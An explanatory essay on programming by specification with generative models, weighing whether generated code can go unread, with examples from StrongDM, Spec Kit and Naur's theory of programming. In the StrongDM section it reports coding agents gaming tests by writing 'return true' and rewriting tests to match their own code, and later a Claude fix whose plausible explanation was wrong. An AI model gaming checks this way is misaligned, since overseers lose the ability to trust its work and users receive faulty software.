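# Programming by specification with generative models, and the risk of generated code that nobody checks

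## What changes when a model writes the program

Programming by specification means describing what software must do and letting a tool write the code. The idea is decades old, but in the 2020s the tool became a generative model, which learns from large amounts of text and code and can write working programs from a request in ordinary language. Such a request rarely specifies every detail of the program, so the model fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely. If nobody checks the code, it can run for months with an undetected fault.

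Most of the vocabulary for discussing this risk predates generative models. A specification states what a program must do, but not how. It can be written as plain sentences, worked examples, tests or mathematics. The implementation is the code that meets the specification. Generated code is code that a generative model writes from a person's request or specification. A coding agent is a model that works over many steps with little supervision, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and revising the code.

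A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The author usually submits the change as a pull request, a page where the reviewer can see the altered lines and comment on them. An audit is any examination of generated code, by a person or a tool, that could lead to its rejection. Code review is one form of audit, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code for known fault patterns without running it, is another. A latent defect is a fault in the code that causes no visible failure until some later input, load or attack triggers it.

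### A refund that is right in April

Suppose a company sells a subscription for $10 per calendar month, and a programmer asks a model to "refund the unused part of a monthly subscription". A customer pays on the first of the month and cancels after 10 days. The model might write a program that divides the unused days by the number of days in that month and refunds that fraction of the price. Or it might write one that treats every month as 30 days long. Both programs are short, both run, and a programmer could defend either, since some contracts define a month as 30 days.

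| Customer cancels after 10 days in | Program that counts the days | Program that assumes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| April (30 days) | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| May (31 days) | $6.77 | $6.67 |
| February (28 days) | $6.43 | $6.67 |

If a customer pays a price P for a month of n days and cancels after using d of them, the program that counts the days in the month refunds P(1 − d/n), and the program that assumes 30 days refunds P(1 − d/30). The refunds differ by P × d × (1/30 − 1/n). They are equal when the month has 30 days or the customer cancels before using any.

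The request fits both programs, because "the unused part" of a month could be calculated either way. A test doesn't help if the programmer happens to set it in April and expects $6.67. The two formulas are identical in a 30-day month, so both programs would pass a test for every day of April, June, September and November. Both would also pass a test that a customer who cancels at once gets the full $10 back. Only a test in a month of another length can separate them, and only if whoever writes it works out the expected refund independently, which in May is $6.77. Someone who runs the 30-day program in May and copies its answer into the test will record $6.67 as correct.

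A demonstration is no better. Suppose a manager watches a colleague cancel a trial account in May, with about two thirds of the month left on a $10 plan. The manager sees a refund of $6.67, which looks right.

If the company's terms promise money back for each unused day of the actual month, the program that assumes 30-day months has a latent defect. An error of ten cents is small, but over 100,000 such cancellations it would add up to $10,000. The company also owes nothing to a customer who cancels on 31 May after using all 31 days, but the program subtracts 31 from 30 and calculates a refund of minus 33 cents. Depending on how the rest of the system handles a negative refund, the customer gets a small charge or the cancellation fails. Neither happens until someone cancels on the 31st. Someone who read the code would have had a chance of noticing the defect, because the number 30 is visible,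 but would still have had to ask whether it was correct.

### Compilers and models

Programmers have relied on machine-written code since the first compilers appeared in the 1950s. A compiler uses fixed rules to translate a complete program in a programming language into instructions that a processor can run. The definition of the language gives each expression a meaning, and a correct compiler must produce instructions with that meaning. Two compilers may produce different instructions, and one may make the program faster, but the results must agree except where the language leaves them undefined. For example, every correct compiler translates a line that divides by 30 into instructions that divide by 30. A compiler would report an error if given the sentence "refund the unused part of a monthly subscription", so a programmer must first turn the request into code and decide details it leaves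 open, such as how long a month is.

A generative model accepts the sentence and builds the program in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the request and the code so far. The software then usually draws one piece at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Where the program needs the length of the month, either a call to a calendar function or the constant 30 may appear. The rest of the code follows from that choice and looks equally deliberate in both cases. Another run on the same request may produce the other one. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) draws on an analysis by Meske and colleagues and describes the change as a shift from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference.

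The main difference is that an incomplete request fits many programs, so something other than the programmer's intention has to select one. Randomness matters less. An operator can turn it down, and a model that wrote 30 on every run would still be using a month length that nobody chose. A coding agent that tests its own work can rule out programs that fail, but both refund programs pass a test set in April, however many times the agent runs it, because April has 30 days.

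The variation shows up in practice. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) reports on trials of several new tools at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. One of them, Tessl, turned a written specification into a single file of code. Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification, got different results, and made the specification more and more specific to get repeatable output. The report is good evidence that this variation happens, but it gives no counts and Tessl was in private beta at the time, so we can't infer how often it happens.

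Some generators use fixed rules to produce code from a more abstract description, and they belong in the same category as compilers. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example of engine control in cars. Engineers draw the control algorithm as a block diagram in a program called Simulink and simulate it until it behaves correctly. Because the diagram is complete, a certified generator can then turn it into C code without filling in missing details, and nobody edits that code by hand.

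Böckeler worked on similar projects for business software, where the team wrote specifications in a restricted formal language and built its own generators. The approach never became widely used in that field. Böckeler found that it had an awkward level of abstraction and too much overhead. A model removes much of that overhead by accepting ordinary prose, but this loses an advantage of the restricted languages, which was that tools could help a writer make the specification valid, complete and consistent. Such a tool could have rejected a refund rule that didn't specify the length of a month.

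### Three degrees of spec-driven development

One way to reduce the guessing is to write more down before the model starts. In spec-driven development, people mainly maintain the written specification, and the code is generated from it. The stock example of a request that such a specification should replace is "add photo sharing to my app". Piskala notes that this leaves the model to guess the file format, permissions, size limit, storage location and compression, among other things. Piskala's improved version allows JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 megabytes, names the storage service, shrinks large pictures to 1,024 pixels and lets only the uploader delete them. Piskala considers this enough for a model to produce code that matches the intent, but the improved version still leaves open who may view the photos, which is an important omission in a sharing feature.

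A better specification for the refund might be: multiply the monthly price by the unused days, divide by the number of days in that calendar month, count the day of cancellation as used, and round to the nearest cent. Under these rules, $6.77 is the only right answer in May. The specification still doesn't cover discounts or time zones, and a patient reader could find more gaps.

Practitioners differ over what should happen to the specification once the code exists. Böckeler distinguished three levels in October 2025, and Piskala defines them more fully. In *spec-first* development, the team writes the specification before the code, uses it to guide the initial version, and may then discard it or let it go out of date. The sentence about calendar months would guide the first version and then remain in an old planning document, and a developer who rewrote the billing system a year later would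 have only the code to work from.

In *spec-anchored* development, the team keeps the specification beside the code and changes both together. Automated tests check that the code matches the specification. A common format states each requirement in three clauses, such as "given a $10 plan in May, when the customer cancels after 10 days, then the refund is $6.77." A tool such as Cucumber can run this requirement as a test, which fails if a later change to the code brings back the 30-day month. Piskala recommends spec-anchored development for most software in regular use.

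*Spec-as-source* goes furthest. People edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code whenever the specification changes. Simulink already works this way, and Tessl was exploring the approach for general software when Böckeler tried its tool. Each file the tool generated had a comment at the top warning people not to edit it.

Piskala argues that spec-as-source prevents drift between specification and code because nobody edits the code separately. This is true of a generator with fixed rules, but with a model it holds only for the points the specification settles, because everything else can change each time the model regenerates the code. A refund program that counted the days in each month in one release could assume 30 in the next, after an edit to an unrelated sentence. Böckeler similarly worries that spec-as-source with a model might combine the inflexibility of older formal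 methods with the unpredictability of models. Piskala recommends spec-as-source only in fields where people already have good reason to trust the generator.

Alenezi describes how the method should work when a model generates the code. The specification acts as a boundary. The model may propose any implementation, but only implementations that satisfy the contracts and tests get through. The method can fail at this boundary. If it consists of April tests, both refund programs get through. Piskala calls the resulting mistake false confidence, because a passing test of this kind shows only that the software matches the specification, which may be wrong or incomplete.

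### Spec Kit, step by step

Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit for spec-driven development. It adds a set of commands and document templates to a coding agent. GitHub lists 30 agent integrations and more than 96,000 stars (user bookmarks) for the project, so it has at least attracted a lot of interest. The launch announcement, GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, describes four phases of work, and the programmer is supposed to check the result of each before starting the next.

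In the specify phase, the programmer types a short description of what to build and why, and the agent expands it into a detailed specification. For the refund, the programmer might type the original sentence and get back several paragraphs on who can cancel, what they see and how much they receive. The agent therefore starts guessing before any code exists. But if the specification spells out an assumption such as a 30-day month, someone who knows the company's terms can read it in plain English and remove it.

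In the plan phase the programmer supplies the technical constraints, such as the programming language, the database and any existing payment system, and the agent produces a design. The tasks phase breaks the design into pieces small enough to build and test separately. For example, GitHub suggests replacing "build authentication" with something as narrow as a registration function that checks the format of an email address. The refund might become one task for the calculation and another for instructing the payment provider. In the implement phase the agent writes the code task by task, and the programmer reviews each change. With Spec Kit, as GitHub presented it, programmers still have to read the code, but in smaller portions.

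The process has since grown to nine steps in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*. The programmer first writes a "constitution", a set of principles for the whole project, such as a rule that the software must validate all user input. In the clarify step, which follows specify, the agent asks about anything underspecified and writes the answers into the specification. A checklist lets a reviewer judge whether the requirements are complete and clear. Another command checks the documents for conflicts and gaps. Finally, converge compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for whatever is missing. The programmer repeats the last two steps until converge finds no more gaps.

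The refund calculation depends on clarify, the step designed to raise questions such as how long a month is. GitHub also offers a shorter path for smaller features that skips clarify, and a busy programmer would take it for something as small as a refund calculation. Converge would not make up for the omission, because if the specification doesn't define the length of a month, the tool has nothing to compare the code with.

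The process also relies on the agent to follow its own documents. When Böckeler tried Spec Kit on an existing code base in September 2025, the agent researched which components were already there, then treated its notes on them as new requirements and built duplicates of them all. Böckeler also found the documents so long and repetitive that reviewing code would have been preferable. GitHub has since changed the tool, and a newer model may well make fewer such mistakes. The length of the documents is harder to fix with a better model. People who only skim a specification will miss a wrong guess in it as easily as they would in code.

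### Vibe coding

Vibe coding skips the documents. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 for a free-form conversation with a model in which the programmer largely stops inspecting the code. The programmer asks for something, runs it, describes what looks wrong and asks again. In Alenezi's description, the programmer accepts the program based on how it behaves at that moment, with no blueprint to check it against and often no systematic review. Much of the appeal is that people who cannot program can work this way too. A vibe coder who wanted the refund feature would cancel a trial subscription, see $6.67 appear and move on to the next request.

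Piskala uses "vibe coding" more broadly, for any reliance on loose prompts, whether or not somebody reads the result. The narrower meaning, asking in conversation and accepting the code unread, is more useful for judging risk, because vague prompting and not reading the code are separate habits. A programmer can send a vague request and then read every line of the code, while a team that practises spec-as-source can write an exacting specification and never open the code. GitHub and Alenezi both accept vibe coding for prototypes. GitHub considers it less reliable for mission-critical applications and existing code bases, and Alenezi argues that large organisations need specifications to govern what the model produces.

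### How much code models write

The broadest recent figure comes from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey report by JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools. Between May and July 2026, more than 15,000 professional developers estimated how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they attributed about 47% of it entirely to AI agents, about 38% to themselves with some AI assistance, and about 27% to themselves alone. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

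Developers estimated these figures themselves, and the 47% average counts each developer equally, however much code they produce. If heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, as seems likely, agents write more than 47% of all new code. The share varies widely, and around 22% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code. Agents write an average of 54% to 55% of the code for developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, while programmers in C and C++, languages common in operating systems and embedded devices, still write 38% by hand. Senior developers are more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code.

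AI companies report higher numbers for themselves. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the figure is 90% in both LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's filing to go public, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The two headlines differ on whether the figure covers Claude's code or all of Anthropic's code. Both companies have a commercial interest in high figures because they sell the models, and the percentages depend on whether a company counts lines, changes or something else. JetBrains' survey is the better guide to ordinary practice.

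The share of code that models write also doesn't measure how much code goes unread. JetBrains asked its respondents how the code was produced, and their answers don't show how closely anyone read it afterwards. Google says that human developers review what the models generate, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Programmers and researchers disagree about whether someone must read generated code before people depend on it, and whether reading it is enough. Some think it is enough to check the program's behaviour with tests and scenarios (end-to-end accounts of what a user should be able to do), and that the code can go unread, as compiler output does. Others think people must keep reading the code, either all of it or the parts where a failure would do serious damage. Others want formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the code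 meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input.

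## The view that checking behaviour can replace reading the code

Some programmers now deliberately leave generated code unread. They judge a program by running it, as a demanding customer would, and use the time they once spent on code review to decide what the program should do. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, sums up the approach as "test what it does, not how it does it" and gives the example of a service that supplies live American football scores. Martin would start with what a user needs: scores that match what is happening on the field, no passwords in the logs, and answers within 200 milliseconds. Coding agents would then write the program and the tests. Martin would run the finished service and try hard to break it, without ever opening the code.

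Martin argues that no number of review rounds ever guaranteed a release without bugs, so teams always had to decide how many were worth paying for, and a round by a model costs very little. In Martin's experience, human reviewers sometimes caught important bugs, but most of their comments were about style. Martin also argues that bugs do less harm when the tools that wrote them can find and repair them without taking up anyone's time.

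In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Navan Chauhan, an engineer who has built a system of this kind, argues that code is now easy to produce but changes that someone has good reason to trust are still scarce. Chauhan wants each pull request to include the agent's plan, a run that shows the bug, a run that shows it has gone, and a note on whatever is still uncertain. A developer can then ask whether the change does the right thing without spending half an hour working it out from the changed lines.

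Martin admits, "It isn't safe to stop reading code." Some bugs will reach users, and teams lose the knowledge of their code base that they used to gain from review. Martin accepts this in return for speed, but still writes the requirements and runs the final trial personally, because several models can agree on the wrong thing if the requirements are wrong.

### StrongDM's software factory

The best-known attempt to work this way comes from StrongDM, a company whose products control employees' access to servers, databases and online services. In July 2025 its co-founder and technology chief, Justin McCarthy, set up a three-person team with Chauhan and Jay Taylor. In February 2026 McCarthy published the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He added that a team spending less than $1,000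 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement.

Dan Shapiro puts this way of working at the top of his scale of AI-assisted programming and calls it the "dark software factory", after plants where robots work with the lights off (reported in Willison 2026, *The Five Levels*).

McCarthy traces the idea to a version of the Claude 3.5 model from October 2024. Agents using earlier models accumulated misunderstandings and incompatible parts as they worked on a program until it collapsed, but with this version, long runs began to improve programs. The team started with a hunch that it could avoid handwritten code entirely, but didn't get far until it added tests.

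McCarthy reports that the agents soon got around the tests by writing "return true", which makes a function return true whatever its input. Suppose a function has to decide whether a user may open a database, and the only test uses an administrator. A function containing only that line passes the test, but it also lets in everyone else. Agents could also rewrite tests stored beside the code to match whatever the code did.

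The team therefore moved to scenarios, and often stored them outside the code base where the coding agents couldn't see them. McCarthy compares them to held-out data in machine learning, which researchers keep out of a model's training and use afterwards to check whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Simon Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, compared the arrangement to hiring an outside firm to test a product aggressively, which is expensive but works well. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) called the rule against review the most interesting part of the method, and was struck that the team applied it to security software.

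StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a process that starts from a "seed", which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing code base. Agents write code, the scenarios test it, and the results go back to the agents. The loop runs until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing.

This feedback makes the scenarios less independent than held-out data should be. If agents submit 20 faulty programs, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring the scenarios to keep passing will catch some of these programs. Scenarios that had played no part in the loop would be a better final check.

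StrongDM's software manages permissions across other companies' services, so a realistic scenario has to involve them. Running thousands of trials against the real services would hit usage limits and trigger their defences against abuse, so the team had agents build working copies, or "digital twins", of Okta (which handles employee logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the public documentation for a service's API (the interface other programs use to connect to it) and had the agent write an imitation. Taylor later added that the team aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries developers use to connect to the real service.

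According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences. With the copies, the team can run scenarios thousands of times an hour, repeat the same conditions exactly, and simulate failures that would be dangerous on a live system. Willison saw a copy of Slack in which a stream of simulated new employees introduced themselves and then asked for access to other simulated systems.

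The team released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, as three specification documents and no code, with a note telling people to give the documents to their own coding agent. It also released CXDB, a database for agents' conversation histories, which contains about 32,000 lines of code.

This shows that three people could build an elaborate system without writing code by hand. It is much weaker evidence that the products are sound, because McCarthy gives no satisfaction score for any product and no count of defects found later. Willison saw demonstrations and had doubts about the cost, which at McCarthy's benchmark is about $20,000 a month per engineer.

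### What a satisfaction score can hide

The team stopped asking whether every test passed, because much of its software has a generative model inside it and behaves a little differently on each run. It now measures what McCarthy calls satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would likely satisfy the user. A model often judges whether a run would do so.

Suppose a team tests two versions of a program that manages employees' access, with 1,000 runs each.

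| Scenario | Runs | Version A satisfies | Version B satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee gets access to Slack | 400 | 395 | 400 |
| Manager approves access to a shared folder | 400 | 395 | 400 |
| Departing employee loses all access | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |

Both versions score 99%. Each of version A's ten failures delays someone who is entitled to access, and that person will probably complain within the hour. Version B's ten failures let people who have left the company open its files, and nobody complains because the people who notice benefit. If a delay costs $5 and a leaver with access costs $20,000 on average, version A's failures cost $50 and version B's cost $200,000.

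Scores for each scenario would expose this difference, because version B passes only 95% of the runs in which someone leaves. A team could also refuse to release anything that fails a critical scenario even once. Neither measure helps with a failure too rare to appear in the runs. If a severe fault occurs in one use in 10,000, the probability that 1,000 runs will all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the program may well score 100%.

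StrongDM's service copies are most useful here. At 3,000 runs an hour, ten hours give 30,000 runs, which lowers the chance of missing the same fault to about 5%. But the calculation assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones. If no simulated customer ever cancels a subscription on the 31st, even a million runs will miss the 30-day program's negative refund.

The score also depends on the judge. A refund of $6.67 to a customer owed $6.77 would "likely satisfy" most people, and a model acting as judge would have no basis for rejecting it unless the scenario gave the right amount.

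### An agent that rebuilds itself

If people don't read the code, the obvious alternative is to read the specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) tested how much a short specification could achieve. Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, first had a model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. It covered the agent's commands and settings, its handling of conversations and errors, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results.

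Monperrus gave this specification to Claude Code, an existing coding agent running the Sonnet 4.6 model, with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code produced a working agent that needed no manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it produced a second working agent. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and counted them as working because they satisfied the specification.

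The experiment copies a milestone in compiler history. Programmers often write a new compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Hart and Levin at MIT did this for Lisp in 1962. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the lasting product and that the code is disposable because anyone can regenerate it. On this view, teams should review the specification in full and rebuild the code on demand.

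Rebuilding an agent is easier than it sounds, because the agent is a fairly simple program that sends requests to a language model and acts on the replies. The model does the hard part and doesn't change. The standard for success is also looser than it is for compilers. A compiler's developers can have it compile itself repeatedly and check that successive copies match byte for byte, whereas Monperrus's two agents only had to satisfy the same 926-word specification and could differ on anything it left out. The experiment shows that a model can build a program from a short specification. It doesn't show that automatic checks would have caught a bad result, because Monperrus checked both programs by hand.

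Monperrus suggests finding gaps in a specification by giving it to two engineers or two independent models and comparing how the resulting programs behave. Where the programs differ, the specification is ambiguous. In the refund example, this would expose the missing rule about months if one program counted the days, the other assumed 30, and someone compared them in May. If both programs assumed 30 days, they would agree and the gap would remain.

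The argument for auditing specifications also depends on keeping them short. Monperrus recommends no more than 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. Attractor's specification has about 34,900 words, which would take almost six hours at the same pace. Monperrus takes Attractor as evidence that long specifications can still work, but warns that they are harder to verify and may contain contradictions that appear only in complicated cases. Böckeler's trouble with Spec Kit's long documents also suggests that length is a problem.

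### The compiler argument

Advocates of leaving generated code unread often compare the model to a compiler. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an undated essay by a critic, summarises their argument: "You don't review the compiler output, why review the LLM output?" (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of generative model that writes code.) Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) records a longer version from an industry conference. When languages such as C became popular about forty years ago, some programmers objected that C gave them less control than assembly language, a readable form of the processor's own instructions. They lost the argument, and today hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces. On this argument, a model that turns English into code is the next step up in abstraction, and programmers will stop reading code too.

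People can safely ignore a lower layer such as compiler output because the compiler works under a fixed contract. The rules of the Java language, for example, fill 892 pages, as *Nondeterminism's not the problem* points out. If a correct Java program misbehaves, someone can show which rule the compiler broke and repair the compiler. When a model generating code assumes a 30-day month, it breaks no such rule, so the tool has no fault to repair.

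Trail of Bits, a security firm, looked for a request with no ambiguity and asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three wrote the obvious Python function, and none pointed out that it can behave differently from the original. A C integer usually has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define the result of adding one to that, whereas Python returns 2,147,483,648.

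The example is less damaging than it looks, because a translator is free to choose any result where C doesn't define one. The Python version is wrong only if the rest of the program relied on how a particular C compiler behaved. Trail of Bits accepts that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected. Later models may well mention the difference, but they wouldn't know what the author expected either.

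The other familiar difference between compilers and generative models is repeatability, but it matters less, as the refund example showed. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a hypothetical compiler that chooses at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value. Its output would differ every time, but it would be just as useful as an ordinary compiler, because every version would do what the source program specified.

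Repeatability matters when a team regenerates its code. Two builds compiled from the same source behave the same way, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. Code that a model regenerates may behave differently from the previous version, so a test result applies only to the version tested. A team that treats code as disposable must therefore repeat all its checks on each new version, as StrongDM's thousands of runs an hour would allow.

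*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes what would make the compiler argument hold. It presents a language in which people write only formal specifications and a model writes the code. Before the tool accepts a program, the model must supply a machine-checked proof that the specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input.

The specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list has two lines: the result is in the list, and no number in the list is greater than the result. For the list 3, 8, 5, only 8 satisfies both. Without the second line, all three numbers qualify, so Djinnlang rejects the specification. It would also reject any formal version of the refund request that allowed both $6.77 and $6.67 in May.

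Henniger and colleagues argue that there is almost never a need to read the code if this condition holds and a second proof shows that the code matches the specification. The specification can still be wrong, and it doesn't limit how long the program takes, so a model could write code that is very slow on certain inputs. The programmer also has to write in a formal language and so loses the main convenience of asking in English. StrongDM's scenarios don't provide such a guarantee, so the comparison with compilers cannot justify leaving its code unread.

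### Trust that rests on measured behaviour

*But LLMs are not deterministic!*, another undated essay, defends the comparison without needing a contract. It points out that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. The timing of tasks is unpredictable and outside libraries change without warning, and engineers manage both with checks and error handling. They can do the same with a model, because it is easy to run generated code and compare its output with the intended result.

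The reply has some force. Few compilers have been proved correct, and most programmers trust theirs because it has passed large test suites and compiled a vast number of other people's programs without trouble. That trust also rests on measured behaviour. But a newly generated program has no such history, only the evidence that its own team collects.

Running a program can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Trail of Bits describes a user whose copy of Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting plagiarised code, had crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a particular function, rewrote it and submitted a pull request. The tool's developer found the explanation plausible, and the new version no longer crashed, but it produced no output and failed the tool's tests. The original function had been fine, and the crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation.

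Checks of this kind need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the generated code. The clearest case is replacing an old system. Mechanical Orchard, which sells this service and so has an interest in the argument, notes that the old system already supplies the answers. If the old billing program refunds $6.77 in May and the new one refunds $6.67, the comparison reveals the mismatch even if nobody has thought about the length of months. It covers only the inputs tried and preserves the old system's mistakes, but it needs far less foresight than writing scenarios from scratch.

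New software has no older system to check it against, so StrongDM's team had to decide what its scenarios should contain. Agents built both the product and the service copies. Critiques such as Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) question this arrangement because of shared blind spots and legal responsibility.

To justify leaving generated code unread, StrongDM's *Techniques* likens it to the "opaque weights" of a trained model, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Nobody reads the weights before using a model, and people judge it by what it does. *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*, a page on a personal notes site, objects that weights are opaque to everyone, whereas people and tools can read code. A team that leaves its code unread therefore gives up evidence. The same page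 records a prediction that code produced this way will show the familiar faults of machine learning, such as shortcuts that satisfy the checks and fail elsewhere.

### StrongDM's project since February 2026

Delinea, a company that sells identity security, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, within a month of McCarthy's announcement (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that uses StrongDM's technology and is meant partly for software factories. When an automated process reaches a risky step, such as releasing software to customers, it stops until a named person approves the step with a physical key. The approval proves that a person was present and agreed, but that person doesn't have to have read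 the code, so a team could use the product and still keep McCarthy's rule against review.

Chauhan's advice from May 2026 is also more cautious than the original rules. Chauhan prefers to let obvious changes through automatically and have risky ones wait for a person, and warns that a factory can fail if the check tests the wrong thing, the agent learns to satisfy the check instead of the user, or the copy of an outside service drifts from the real one. McCarthy has since founded a company called Diffusion, which, according to a speaker profile on the conference site Sched, builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

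Dexter Horthy, the founder of a company that makes tools for working with coding agents, has moved further from this view. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy describes going from advising people to read the plans and skip the code to doubting that models can write good code unattended. Horthy is mainly concerned about design, because models do well on tasks with clear limits but struggle with the long-term consequences of how they structure a program. A scenario that shows a program works doesn't show how hard the program will be to change later.

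## The view that people must still read the code, all of it or where failure is costly

In its strict form, this view is that whoever ships code must understand it, no matter who or what wrote it. In *Read the code*, Reece applies this rule to app development, reading everything a model produces and sometimes editing it. Reece finds that skimming the code takes hardly any time, and argues that it would be hard to keep improving an app without knowing its basic structure. This argument is close to Horthy's worry about design. Reece also uses it to answer the comparison with compilers, since a model, unlike a compiler, decides how an app is structured.

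People who would read only the code where failure is costly, and leave low-risk code to tests and tools, also assume that a team gets something from reading code that it doesn't get from running the program.

### Being on call

In many teams that build a service, developers take turns being on call to repair it at night or over a weekend. Böckeler argues in *I still care about the code* (2025) that this duty makes developers more responsible. Böckeler suggests that anyone tempted to leave generated code unread imagine being on call for it, and ask when they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Most teams, Böckeler points out, hesitate to automatically accept even routine updates to outside libraries.

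The refund program could easily cause such a night if its negative refunds on the 31st make cancellations fail. A developer who remembers that the code divides by 30 can guess the cause from the date. One who has never opened the code must find the calculation or ask an agent to find it. The agent may well find it within a minute, but someone still has to decide whether to release its fix. If the agent sets negative refunds to zero, cancellations work again, but everyone who cancels partway through a 31-day month still gets too little.

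Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that knowing their code deeply helped them fix such problems faster, though this finding is not based on measured repair times.

Böckeler wants to keep up with at least the test code. Beyond that, Böckeler weighs the impact of a failure, its probability and the chance of catching it, and doesn't conclude that people must read everything. The argument for understanding the whole program is older.

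### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur regarded code, manuals and specifications as secondary products that can never hold the whole theory.

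One of his two main examples is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The existing structure had suitable facilities, and the documents discussed them at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

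Naur thought the members of group A had abilities that documents couldn't pass on. They could explain what each part of the program corresponded to in the world and why it was written that way. They could also see which existing feature a new demand resembled, and so fit the change into the design. Naur believed nobody could reduce this last ability to rules, just as nobody can list the criteria for recognising a face.

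In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, although it may keep running and producing useful results. This shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

If a model writes a program and nobody reads it, no team has ever had its full theory, so by Naur's definition the program is dead on the day of its release. The programmer who requested the refund feature has a good part of the theory, because they know what refunds are for and perhaps what the company's terms promise. But they don't know where the length of a month enters the calculation, or why it is 30. A person who wrote the code would have had some reason for the 30 and might still remember it. With generated code, there may be no reason except that 30 was a likely thing for the model to write.

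### Whether a specification or a model can fill the gap

A specification can supply some of what is missing. If it requires the program to divide by the number of days in the calendar month, a maintainer can see that the 30 is wrong. But suppose the company introduces a plan billed every four weeks. Most of these billing periods span two calendar months, so the rule no longer determines the divisor. A maintainer who knows that the rule exists because the company promised a refund for each unused day will divide by 28. The team can and should add that reason to the specification, but the next change may depend on a reason that nobody thought to write down.

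However, Naur overstates his argument. He calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, then allows that a team might attempt it in exceptional situations, at a high cost. His evidence is two cases from his own or colleagues' experience, with no comparison group.

Naur advised throwing away a dead program's code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. Monperrus also treats code as disposable, but for a different reason. Naur wanted the new team to build its own theory of the program while rewriting it. If an agent does the rewriting, the company still has nobody who understands the code.

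A model that explains code on request is a harder case for Naur than the documents he had in mind, which couldn't answer questions. Current models can explain code, offer justifications and answer questions, which is much of what Ryle's idea of a theory requires. They also have general knowledge that no manual contains, so a model asked what might go wrong with the refund program would probably mention months with 31 days.

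A model can recover a lot about how a program works but much less about what the company wanted, because it can't recover an intention that nobody had. If a maintainer asks why the program assumes a 30-day month, the model may generate the explanation that many contracts define a month that way. This is true and would have been a sensible reason, but nobody at the company chose it, and the maintainer could easily mistake the explanation for a record of a decision.

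### Code review at Microsoft

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes how developers on a team traditionally learned how a system fitted together as a side effect of reviewing each other's code. Handing review to machines would end that, so it matters how much of review was finding defects rather than spreading this understanding.

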